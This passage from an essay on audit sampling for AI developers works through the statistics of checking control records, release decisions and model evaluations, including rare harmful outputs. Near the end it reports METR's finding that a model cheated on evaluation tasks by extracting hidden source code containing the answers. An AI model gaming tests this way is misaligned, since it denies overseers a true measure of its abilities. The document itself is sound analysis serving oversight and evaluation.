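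A reader who sees a clean report but doesn't know whether the auditor found anything should therefore put the risk at 5 per cent in this example, while one who knows that the auditor found nothing should put it at 33 per cent. This counterintuitive result follows from assuming that each claim contains at most one misstatement and that correcting it makes the claim true. In practice, finding one unlisted model might make the auditor suspect that there are others. Either way, an audit report would be much easier to interpret if it listed what the auditor found and what the company changed.

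### An illustrative scale for the AI Assurance Levels

We need a detection risk for each assurance level to calculate how much an AI auditor would have to examine. Brundage and colleagues give no percentages, although they expect an AAL-4 auditor to have measured the few important sources of error that remain. We assumed the detection risks in this table for illustration, and they do not come from any proposal for AI audits.

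| Level | Assumed detection risk | Posterior risk if the starting chance is 10% | If it is 50% | If it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | 30% | 3.2% | 23% | 73% |
| AAL-2 | 10% | 1.1% | 9% | 47% |
| AAL-3 | 5% | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |
| AAL-4 | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

The values have some connection to financial practice. If the auditor gives no credit for low inherent risk or good controls, detection risk equals audit risk. On that basis, 30 per cent falls within Lok's range for limited assurance and 10 per cent is on the border with reasonable assurance. The European Court of Auditors would require 5 per cent, and 1 per cent is the strictest figure in Lok's range. This places ordinary reasonable assurance somewhere around AAL-2 and AAL-3, which roughly fits the descriptions of those levels. But 40, 15, 5 and 2 per cent might have been equally sensible choices.

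How much the reader doubted the claim before the audit matters about as much as the level. On these figures, someone who begins 90 per cent sure that a developer's claim is false would still have more doubt after an AAL-3 audit than a neutral reader after an AAL-1 audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest using higher levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. If this happens, AAL-3 and AAL-4 reports may tend to cover claims that were more doubtful before the audit, so a higher level would not necessarily mean a lower posterior risk.

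Each detection risk applies only to the kinds of misstatement that audits at that level are meant to catch. AAL-1 audits cannot detect intentional concealment, so their detection risk for deliberately hidden misstatements is close to 100 per cent. If one in five of the misstatements that get past a developer's controls were deliberately hidden, and AAL-2 auditors missed these too, overall detection risk would be 44 per cent at AAL-1 (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20) and 28 per cent at AAL-2 (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20). Extra sampling could not bring either figure below 20 per cent.

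## Sampling a developer's decisions and control records

An auditor who has chosen a detection risk can work out how many of a developer's records to check. The records might be approvals for staff to access the model weights, exceptions managers granted to a safety rule, or reviews of code changes. A large developer probably creates thousands of such records a year, too many for an auditor to read.

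### How many clean records are enough

The auditor also needs a tolerable rate, the highest share of failures they are prepared to accept. Suppose this is 5 per cent, and exactly 5 per cent of the approvals are faulty. An approval picked at random has a 95 per cent chance of being sound, so the chance that n approvals in a row are all sound is 0.95ⁿ. In that case the auditor finds nothing wrong and misses the problem. To keep the chance of this down to the detection risk, the auditor sets:

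(1 − tolerable rate)ⁿ = detection risk

Taking logarithms gives the sample size:

n = ln(detection risk) ÷ ln(1 − tolerable rate)

For a detection risk of 5 per cent, the formula gives −2.996 ÷ −0.0513, or 58.4, which the auditor rounds up to 59. The next table applies the formula to the illustrative detection risks for the four assurance levels, treating all detection risk as sampling risk.

| Level | Detection risk | Tolerable rate 10% | Tolerable rate 5% | Tolerable rate 1% | Tolerable rate 0.1% |
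|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | 30% | 12 | 24 | 120 | 1,204 |
| AAL-2 | 10% | 22 | 45 | 230 | 2,302 |
| AAL-3 | 5% | 29 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| AAL-4 | 1% | 44 | 90 | 459 | 4,603 |

Greater confidence requires relatively few extra records. Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-4 cuts detection risk by a factor of 30 but requires less than four times as many records. At a 5 per cent tolerable rate, each halving of the detection risk adds only about 14 records. A stricter tolerable rate requires many more, and going from 5 per cent to 1 per cent multiplies the number of records by about five at every level.

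The choice of tolerable rate therefore needs more justification than the choice of confidence level. If a developer issued 10,000 approvals and a sample of 59 contained no faulty ones, almost 500 of the approvals could still be faulty. That might be acceptable if the fault is a late signature, but not if the fault is that someone copied the model weights without permission.

Financial auditors mostly use the looser rates. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the Big Four and two other international firms. The firms that gave figures for tests of controls used tolerable rates of 5 to 10 per cent and typically planned for no failures. At confidence levels of 90 to 95 per cent, this meant samples of 22 to 59 items. A former US fuel regulation, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Sample size guidelines* (2021), required a sample of 29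 from any population of 66 or more, which matches the formula for 95 per cent confidence and a 10 per cent tolerable rate.

The formula also assumes that the auditor picks records at random. Five of the six firms allowed haphazard selection, in which auditors pick items without a system, and only one of the five said it required a larger sample to compensate. An auditor who scrolls through a list and clicks on entries may unconsciously favour short or familiar ones, and the formula can't correct for that.

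### When one record fails

If the auditor checks 59 approvals and finds one without a valid signature, the sample no longer supports the 5 per cent limit. Even if 7.8 per cent of all approvals were faulty, a sample of 59 would have a 5 per cent chance of containing at most one failure. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 8 per cent. Failures raise the limit for larger samples too. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, taken from the AICPA's sampling guide, gives an upper limit of 1.0 per cent for 300 items with no failures, 1.6 per cent with one and 2.1 per cent with two.

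An auditor who decides in advance to allow one failure needs to check 93 approvals instead of 59. Starting with 59 and checking another 34 only if one fails gives a bad control a second chance to pass, as retesting a failed balance does. If the true failure rate is 5 per cent, this raises the chance of wrongly accepting the control from just under 5 per cent to about 7.5 per cent.

Two surveyed firms let auditors double the sample and accept the control if they find no more failures. With an initial sample of 59 records, this raises the risk of wrongly accepting the control only to about 5.6 per cent. Another firm told Christensen and colleagues that it typically doesn't expand the sample, because it would probably find more failures, and is more likely to change its other tests. Several firms look for a second control that would have caught the same problem.

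The cause of the failure may matter more than the revised percentage. If the approval system was down for a week and staff skipped the signature only then, the auditor can check every approval from that week. If a manager gave a contractor access to the weights in return for a favour, that single case could be material even if the other 9,999 approvals were perfect.

A plan that allows no failures will also reject many good controls. If only 1 per cent of approvals are faulty, a sample of 59 has a 45 per cent chance of including at least one faulty approval, which would cause the control to be rejected. With a sample of 93 and one failure allowed, the chance of rejection falls to about 24 per cent. A developer with good controls might prefer to pay for the larger sample.

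### When there are only a few decisions

The formula assumes that the population is very large, which isn't true of release decisions. A developer might make 12 in a year, counting updates and limited previews as well as major launches. Suppose one was bad because the company released the model before finishing its tests. An auditor who checks 11 of the 12 at random has a one-in-twelve (8.3 per cent) chance of leaving out the bad one, so 95 per cent confidence requires checking all 12.

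If two of the twelve decisions were bad, checking nine would be enough. The auditor would miss both only if they were among the three unchecked decisions, and the chance of that is (3/12) × (2/11), or 4.5 per cent.

| Level | Detection risk | Decisions to check out of 12 if one is bad | If two are bad | If three are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | 30% | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| AAL-2 | 10% | 11 | 8 | 6 |
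| AAL-3 | 5% | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| AAL-4 | 1% | 12 | 11 | 9 |

Sampling saves an auditor little work at an AI developer, because a single bad release of a flagship model would be material. The auditor should review every major decision and sample only frequent records, such as access approvals, exceptions and code reviews.

Some of those populations are still small enough that the sample size needs correcting. The plant-protection body NAPPO publishes sample sizes for detecting infestation in a lot of goods, and the same mathematics applies here. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad item in a lot of 200, an inspector needs to check 155 items if 1 per cent are bad and 105 if 2 per cent are. The formula for large populations would give 299 and 149. An auditor could use the smaller figures for a developer that issued 200 approvals for access to its model weights.

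### The sample sizes auditors customarily use

Many auditors use standard sample sizes instead of calculating one each time. HUD OIG's *Attribute Sampling* (2011), part of an official guide for audits of housing programmes funded by the US government, sets minimums for populations of more than 200. For an important requirement, auditors check at least 65 items at a 5 per cent tolerable rate or 35 at 10 per cent. For a less important one, they check at least 50 at 5 per cent or 25 at 10 per cent. All four minimums are slightly higher than the sample sizes the formula gives.

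The guide's minimums are much lower for smaller populations. They are 20 items for a population of 100 to 199, 10 for 50 to 99, five for 20 to 49, and fewer than five for anything smaller. If five records out of 100 are faulty, a sample of 20 has a 32 per cent chance of missing them all. If one of 12 release decisions is bad, an auditor could check four and have only a one-in-three chance of finding it.

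HUD OIG presents these figures as minimums and lists reasons to check more, including a first audit, high staff turnover, poor controls and an unusually large volume of activity. The first outside audits of AI developers will meet at least one of these conditions.

Other customary sample sizes depend on how often a control operates. The table compares figures that an accountant posted on Audit Assistant's page *What is an appropriate way to select a sample for compliance testing?* with those in Wolters Kluwer's *Sampling theory*. Neither set is an official standard. The last column shows the chance that each sample size would include a failure that happened only once in the year.

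| How often the control operates | Times a year | Audit Assistant | Wolters Kluwer | Chance of finding a single failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annually | 1 | 1 | – | 100% |
| Quarterly | 4 | 2 | – | 50% |
| Monthly | 12 | 2–4 | 2 | 17–33% |
| Weekly | 52 | 10 | 8 | 15–19% |
| Daily | 250 | 20–40 | 30 | 8–16% |
| Several times a day | Over 250 | 25–60 | 30 | Under 24% |

Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software, says auditors usually infer that what is true of the sampled instances is true of all the others, and warns that this inference is often wrong, even in large, well-known organizations. Small samples are easier to defend in a financial audit, where the auditor also tests the accounts directly. An auditor of an AI developer may have no second test like this. If a developer promises a monthly review of who can open the model weights and skips one month, it has broken the promise,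 and an auditor who checks two months out of 12 has a five-in-six chance of missing the skipped month.

The firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed often sampled manual controls but sampled automated ones less often. This makes sense because software with unchanged settings should treat each request the same way. If a program blocks every access request that lacks an approval, the auditor can learn more by testing the program and reviewing its change history than by reading 60 requests. The auditor should also check the occasions when someone overrode the program, which form a separate population.

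### Sampling what staff understand

A code review record shows that someone approved a change, but not that they understood it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. The paper proposes that independent auditors select pieces of research and question the people responsible for them.

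The auditors would first study the code, experiments and records. They would then call a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes, in which staff would explain the work without help from AI. Staff would need a deep understanding of the design, code and process, and good familiarity with the results. They wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does if nobody in the industry could. For each important aspect of the work, at least one person would have to be able to answer questions. If the team failed, the company would pause the work, and any release that depended on it, until the problem was fixed.

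Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits would be needed to find at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These figures follow from the same zero-failure formula and assume that auditors choose the work at random and that failures are independent of each other. The second assumption is doubtful, because a team that has stopped reading its AI-written code will probably fail on most of its projects. Suppose two of a company's 20 teams understand none of their work and the others understand all of theirs. If the teams are equally productive, 10 per cent of the work would fail, and 22 independent audits would miss the problem about 10 per cent of the time. But if all 22 audits covered only four randomly chosen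 teams, the chance of missing both bad teams would be 63 per cent. Auditing every team at least once would find both, provided the meetings worked as intended.

This kind of evidence takes many hours to collect. The proposed pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditor time, or roughly 45 hours per audit, plus 150 hours of staff time, excluding onboarding. On that basis, 59 audits would take about 2,700 auditor hours, and the 299 needed for a 1 per cent tolerable rate would take about 13,600. A strict tolerable rate may be practical for access logs but not for oral examinations.

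Bodkin and colleagues also accept that a pilot without failures would be ambiguous. The staff might understand their work well, or the meetings might be poor at exposing ignorance.

### Choosing records more cleverly

A simple random sample can leave out the records that matter most. Suppose 200 of a developer's 10,000 access approvals concern the model weights and the rest concern ordinary files. A random sample of 59 approvals would contain about one for the weights on average, and would have a 30 per cent chance of containing none.

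Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the population into groups and sampling each one separately. The auditor might check 105 of the 200 approvals for the weights, enough for 95 per cent confidence at a 2 per cent tolerable rate, and 59 of the others, enough for the same confidence at a 5 per cent rate. This takes 164 checks instead of 59, but puts most of them where a failure would do the most harm. HUD OIG similarly requires auditors to treat each of an organization's sites as a separate population when their controls differ significantly. An AI developer that had recently bought a smaller company might need two samples for the same reason.

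In risk-directed sampling, auditors look first at the records they suspect. Suppose managers granted 1,000 exceptions to a safety rule, 20 of them improperly, and a simple program flags 100 as suspicious, including 15 of the improper ones. An auditor who checks 20 of the flagged exceptions at random has a 97 per cent chance of finding an improper one. Checking 20 at random from all 1,000 would give only about a one-in-three chance.

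An auditor sampling code reviews could sensibly start with the developer's busiest automated accounts. In open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that someone other than the author had reviewed about 80 per cent of changes where they detected no use of AI. Among accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, the rate had fallen below 30 per cent. Commercial developers may review changes more strictly.

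A risk-directed sample can't supply a failure rate for the whole population. If the auditor finds nothing among the flagged exceptions, the program may be flagging the wrong ones, and staff who know what triggers a flag can avoid it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want some audits to be random or stratified, and want audits prompted by a warning sign to be reported separately. After a preliminary look, they would let auditors drop a project that was chosen as suspicious but not one chosen at random, because dropping random selections would make the statistics unreliable.

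### Checking records one at a time

With a fixed sample, the auditor has to choose the sample size before knowing how good the records are. In sequential sampling, the auditor updates the result after each record and stops when the evidence is strong enough. The method has to account for checking the result repeatedly, or it creates the same problem as adding 34 approvals after a bad result.

One way to do this is to treat the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that at least 5 per cent of approvals are faulty. Each sound approval multiplies the money by 1.042, and each faulty one cuts it to a fifth. If exactly 5 per cent of approvals are faulty, the bets are fair, since 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 is about 1. At higher rates, the auditor loses on average. So if the claim is true, the auditor has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever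 turning $1 into $20. If the auditor does reach $20, they can reject the claim with 95 per cent confidence, whenever that happens.

With these odds, the auditor can stop after 73 sound approvals. One faulty approval raises the stopping point to 113, and two raise it to 153. When every approval is sound, this plan takes more work than a fixed sample of 59, but unlike the fixed sample, it can still succeed after a single failure.

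*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses this principle to estimate what share of a company's recorded money is misstated. The auditor draws transactions one at a time, giving larger ones a higher chance of selection, and runs a separate betting game against every possible value of the misstated share. The values that the bets have not ruled out form a range, and the auditor stops when the range is narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points wide. In simulations, favouring large transactions let the auditor stop sooner than drawing transactions with equal probability.

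The auditor can also use an AI system's guesses about which transactions are wrong. The range narrows faster if the guesses match what the auditor finds, and the method gradually stops using them if they are useless. The confidence level holds either way. To use the method on control records, an auditor would need a substitute for money. They might, for example, count an approval for the full model weights as equal to 50 approvals for ordinary files, but that number would be a matter of judgement.

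A developer might also let an AI system approve routine requests and ask people to check only some of its decisions. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose which ones. The system attaches a confidence score to each decision. A person reviews every decision that scores below a threshold and spot-checks a fixed share of the rest, say 10 per cent. When a spot check finds a mistake, the threshold rises sharply, because there are probably about nine similar mistakes that nobody checked. When a review below the threshold finds a mistake, the threshold falls slightly.

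Over time, the share of the system's mistakes that escape review settles near a chosen target, even if the confidence scores are poor. In tests on text and image labelling and on screening responses for harm, the share mostly stayed close to the target.

The guarantee is weak when mistakes are rare. With 10 per cent spot checks and a typical step size of 0.05 in the threshold formula, the expected share of mistakes that escape is within 30 ÷ n of the target, where n is the expected number of mistakes. That margin is 3 percentage points for 1,000 mistakes, but 150 points for 20 mistakes, which allows any share at all. A variant limits escaped mistakes as a share of all decisions, which is closer to an auditor's tolerable rate. With the same settings and 10,000 decisions, that share would exceed its target by at most 0.3 points.

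Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the human reviewer is always right. A tired reviewer who approves whatever the AI system suggests would make the method look more successful than it is, because the threshold rises only when a reviewer reports a mistake. An outside auditor would therefore want to repeat a sample of the human reviews.

### When the company supplies the list

All these methods require a complete list of the records, and the list normally comes from the company. Suppose staff accessed the model weights 1,000 times in a year. They used the approval system for 950 of these, and for the other 50 they sent a private message to an administrator, who let them in. An auditor who checked all 950 approvals in the system would find nothing wrong, but could be confident only about the accesses listed there, and would miss the 5 per cent that had no proper approval.

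On the illustrative scale, a 10 per cent chance that all the failures are missing from the list would rule out AAL-3 and AAL-4, and the auditor could reach AAL-2 only by checking every listed record.

A developer's list of records can be incomplete for honest reasons. Homewood and colleagues suggest that AI companies protect sensitive information by being selective about what they share with a reviewer. The auditor should at least find out how many records the company withheld and why.

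HUD OIG requires auditors to check that the population is complete before they draw a sample, for example by reconciling it with other records. An AI auditor could start from the server's log of who opened the weights, draw 59 entries at random, and look for the matching approvals. In the example, the auditor would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50 improper accesses.

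Records of computing use could provide a similar check on a list of research projects. Bodkin and colleagues concede that secret projects could escape their audits, but argue that frontier research needs so much computing power that companies already track who uses it. An auditor could compare the largest jobs on a company's machines with the projects the company disclosed, though this might miss small projects.

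The auditor should also copy the list before announcing which records they want to see, so that nobody can repair or remove those records. The comparison with the server log will reveal nothing if the administrator who let people in privately can edit that log.

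## Sampling evaluations and model behaviour

An auditor can also sample the model's behaviour. A developer's claims about what its model will and won't do depend on evaluation runs, in which someone gives the model a prompt or task and scores the result. Unlike access approvals, these runs don't come from a finite list, because people can write any number of prompts and the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a dangerous answer the next.

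An auditor who wants to know whether the developer reported its test results accurately has to re-run some of the tests. Estimating how often the model could be failing usually requires new tests.

### Re-running the developer's tests

Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-2 auditors to reproduce a sample of internal evaluations to confirm that the developer ran them as described. Part of this is ordinary record checking, such as comparing the model version and settings in the logs with those in the report. The scores are harder to check because they vary from run to run, even if everyone is honest.

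Suppose a developer reports that its model succeeds at 20 per cent of attempts on a set of hacking tasks, but the true rate is 30 per cent. An auditor who accepts a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a correct figure needs about 155 independent runs to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the discrepancy. If the true rate is 25 per cent, the auditor needs about 590 runs.

Re-running a test is also a weak way to catch cherry-picking. If a developer runs a 50-task test five times and reports only the lowest score, a model with a true success rate of 30 per cent will appear to score about 22 or 23 per cent. The auditor's own run of the 50 tasks would average 30 per cent, but single runs typically differ from that average by six or seven points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Asking for the logs of every run would settle the matter with less effort.

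A successful re-run shows only that the developer reported the test correctly. If the test was too easy or the scoring was wrong, the auditor will get the same misleading result.

### The rule of three

For fresh tests, the auditor can turn the zero-failure formula around. The auditor knows the number of runs, n, and wants the highest failure rate, p, that could plausibly have produced no failures. At 95 per cent confidence, this is the rate at which a clean result would have a 5 per cent chance:

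(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The answer is therefore roughly:

p = 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, an auditor who sees no failures in 1,000 independent runs can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent. For confidence levels of 70, 90 and 99 per cent, the 3 becomes 1.2, 2.3 and 4.6. The table uses the illustrative detection risks for the four assurance levels and assumes for now that the test itself works.

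| Level | Detection risk | Upper limit after 1,000 clean runs | Clean runs for a limit of 1 in 10,000 | Clean runs for a limit of 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | 30% | 0.12% | 12,000 | 1.2 million |
| AAL-2 | 10% | 0.23% | 23,000 | 2.3 million |
| AAL-3 | 5% | 0.30% | 30,000 | 3.0 million |
| AAL-4 | 1% | 0.46% | 46,000 | 4.6 million |

A model that handles a million conversations a day could fail in up to 3,000 of them without exceeding a limit of 0.3 per cent, which is far too many if the failure is a working recipe for a nerve agent. The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. If the auditor wrote polite, direct questions, the result is little evidence of how often the model fails when people try to trick it.

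### Runs that repeat each other

Auditors often run each prompt several times, and those runs are not independent, because a prompt that gets a bad answer once is more likely than others to get one again. A standard correction divides the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt.

With 100 prompts, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + (9 × 0.5), or 5.5. The 1,000 runs are then worth about 182 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.3 to about 1.6 per cent.

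A model that fails half the time on a few bad prompts and never on the rest shows why the loss is so large. This pattern produces a correlation of about 0.5. Ten runs of a bad prompt will almost always include a failure, so the auditor has in effect checked 100 prompts once each. If none was bad, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 3 per cent of all such prompts are bad. The model fails on those half the time, so its overall failure rate is at most about 1.5 per cent, close to the figure from the correction.

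At this correlation, 100 prompts can never provide more evidence than 200 independent runs, however often the auditor repeats them. One run on each of 1,000 unrelated prompts would provide as much evidence as 1,000 independent runs. The auditor can't estimate the correlation from a set of runs with no failures, because every run had the same result. The auditor could use the correlation measured on an older model that did fail or, more cautiously, count prompts instead of runs.

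Rewording a prompt can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had an AI model write 25 versions of each of 309 harmful questions, without trying to trick the models under test. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28 per cent with the worst rewording.

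Repeating a prompt is still useful if the claim concerns a persistent attacker. When Angell and colleagues took only Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer to each of 313 harmful questions, 1.6 per cent of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 attempts at each question, the model had given at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. A developer could therefore truthfully claim that its model nearly always refuses, even though a persistent attacker could get harmful answers to most questions.

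### Three successes in ten attempts

Long tasks are expensive, so auditors may have only a handful of runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

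Three successes in 10 attempts give an estimated success rate of 30 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The model would have a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding three or more times if its true rate were 6.7 per cent, and the same chance of succeeding three or fewer times if it were 65 per cent. Thirty successes in 100 attempts would narrow the interval to between 21 and 40 per cent. But AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, so 100 attempts could use 10 billion tokens.

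*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that AISI tested a newer version of the model a month later, and that it completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. The new interval runs from 26 to 88 per cent and overlaps most of the old one, so the apparent doubling could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still have had six or more of the nine successes in 20 attempts about 18 per cent of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before, which is further evidence of improvement.

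Counting only complete successes discards information about how far the other attempts got. AISI also reported that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. An average like this can distinguish two models in fewer attempts than a count of complete successes, provided the steps are a fair measure of progress.

How much the wide interval matters depends on the claim. Three successes disprove the claim that the model cannot carry out the attack. Even at the bottom of the interval, someone who could try 50 times would have about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Ten failures would have been much harder to interpret, because a model that succeeds 26 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row.

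### Forecasting failures too rare to see

If a model's failure rate is well below 1 in n, n runs will almost always show no failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that such a result can't distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from one many orders of magnitude smaller. Researchers have tried several ways to overcome this limitation.

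Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, looked for signs of risk in prompts that had not yet produced a failure. Every prompt has some probability, however small, of producing a given bad behaviour, and most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. The researchers found that these highest probabilities grow predictably as the number of prompts increases.

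In a made-up example, the riskiest of 100 prompts produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 prompts does so once in 1,000. These rates are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from −4 to −3. The method's assumption is that it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would then have an exponent of −2.25, or a rate of about one in 180, and the riskiest of 100,000 a rate of about one in 49. In practice, the researchers fitted the trend to the ten riskiest prompts in the sample.

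Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, but an auditor with 900 clean runs and no forecast would know even less. The forecasts depend on real users writing the same kinds of prompts as the testers. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model, whom an auditor would worry about most.

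The method also requires an estimate of each prompt's probability, which takes many runs to get by repetition. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of runs by adjusting the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, which produces harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each was 1,000 times less likely to come from the original. Each then counts as one-thousandth of a failure, which gives 0.05 failures in 500 runs, or one in 10,000. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling and took 10 to 20 times fewer runs. But their method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on fairly small models that answered single questions without a separate reasoning stage.

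Newer methods also differ in the access they require. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches a model's internal activity for individual rare events, so an auditor would need access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need this access. It provokes severe cases of excessive resource use by a model and estimates how likely they are under ordinary prompts. Across 12 models, the estimates varied substantially with both the model and the kind of prompts assumed, so an auditor would have to justify the choice of prompts as well as the number of runs.

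OpenAI has tried to make its test prompts realistic by reusing old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply from each and had an unreleased model write a new one. They counted the misbehaviour in the new replies to forecast misbehaviour after release, then compared the forecast with what happened.

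For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time, and predictions from the prompts were right 54 per cent of the time. Compared with simply guessing that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average.

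An auditor could use this approach to make a developer's claims testable. Before release, the developer would state the failure rates it expected, and the auditor would check them a few months later. Outsiders can run a rougher version using public conversations. The typical error was a factor of 2.4 using a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data.

The simulation can still miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophe occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is about 10 per cent, and by the rule of three, ruling out such a rate with 95 per cent confidence would take 30 million conversations without a catastrophe. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards, but that works only if they can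 guess which conversations those are.

### The limit that more runs cannot pass

The calculations so far cover only sampling risk. Tests of a model also have non-sampling risk. For example, the tester might run the wrong model or use a scoring program that marks every dangerous answer as safe.

Let q be the probability that the test is blind to the failure in this way, so that the auditor is certain to miss it. With probability 1 − q the test works, and the auditor misses the failure only if all n runs happen to be clean. Adding the two gives:

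detection risk = q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first does not change, so detection risk never falls below q. The table shows this for a model that fails 1 per cent of the time.

| Independent runs | q = 0 | q = 2% | q = 10% | q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 38% | 43% | 56% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 6.8% | 14% | 33% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 2.0% | 10% | 30% |
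| 1 million | 0% | 2.0% | 10% | 30% |

If q is 10 per cent, no number of runs can bring detection risk down to 5 per cent, the figure assumed for AAL-3. The same is true if q is 5 per cent. Below that, the number of runs needed rises as q approaches 5 per cent, from 299 if q is zero to 455 if q is 4 per cent and 683 if q is 4.9 per cent.

This also limits how much a clean result should change a reader's mind. With q at 10 per cent, finding nothing can cut the odds of a problem by at most a factor of ten, whether the auditor ran the model a thousand times or a million. After a million runs, the rule of three would give a very tight bound on the failure rate in the test, but that bound would not account for q.

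Some faults cause a test to miss only some failures of each kind, and the auditor can make up for those with more runs. If a scoring program misses half of all failures at random, 1,000 runs give about as much assurance as 500 scored correctly. The auditor could measure the miss rate by having experts score some of the same answers. But if the program misses every failure of one kind, such as those in a language it handles badly, no number of runs will detect that kind, and q applies.

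### How far tests have been off

No one has directly measured q for safety tests, but there are several measurements of faults that a larger sample would not have fixed.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup, and the result depended on what it did with those attempts:

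| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The interval around the first estimate includes neither of the other two. More runs would probably narrow it, but they couldn't show whether a model that finds the answer key should count as capable. Cheating arguably shows skill, particularly if the danger is that a model might break into systems, but it could also hide that the model can't do the work. METR did not consider any of the figures robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

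The test questions can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro are collections of programming tasks from real software projects. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, partly because of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the tasks or answers in training, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken.

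Mathematics tests have similar flaws. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, came out on 12 June and addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems.

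A test with 30 per cent broken tasks does not have a q of 30 per cent, because the other tasks still work. But the broken tasks could hide that a model has crossed a safety threshold. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that solves 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and 30 per cent of the tasks reject every correct answer. A model that solves 71 per cent of the working tasks would score about 50 per cent overall, below the threshold, every time the auditor ran the test.

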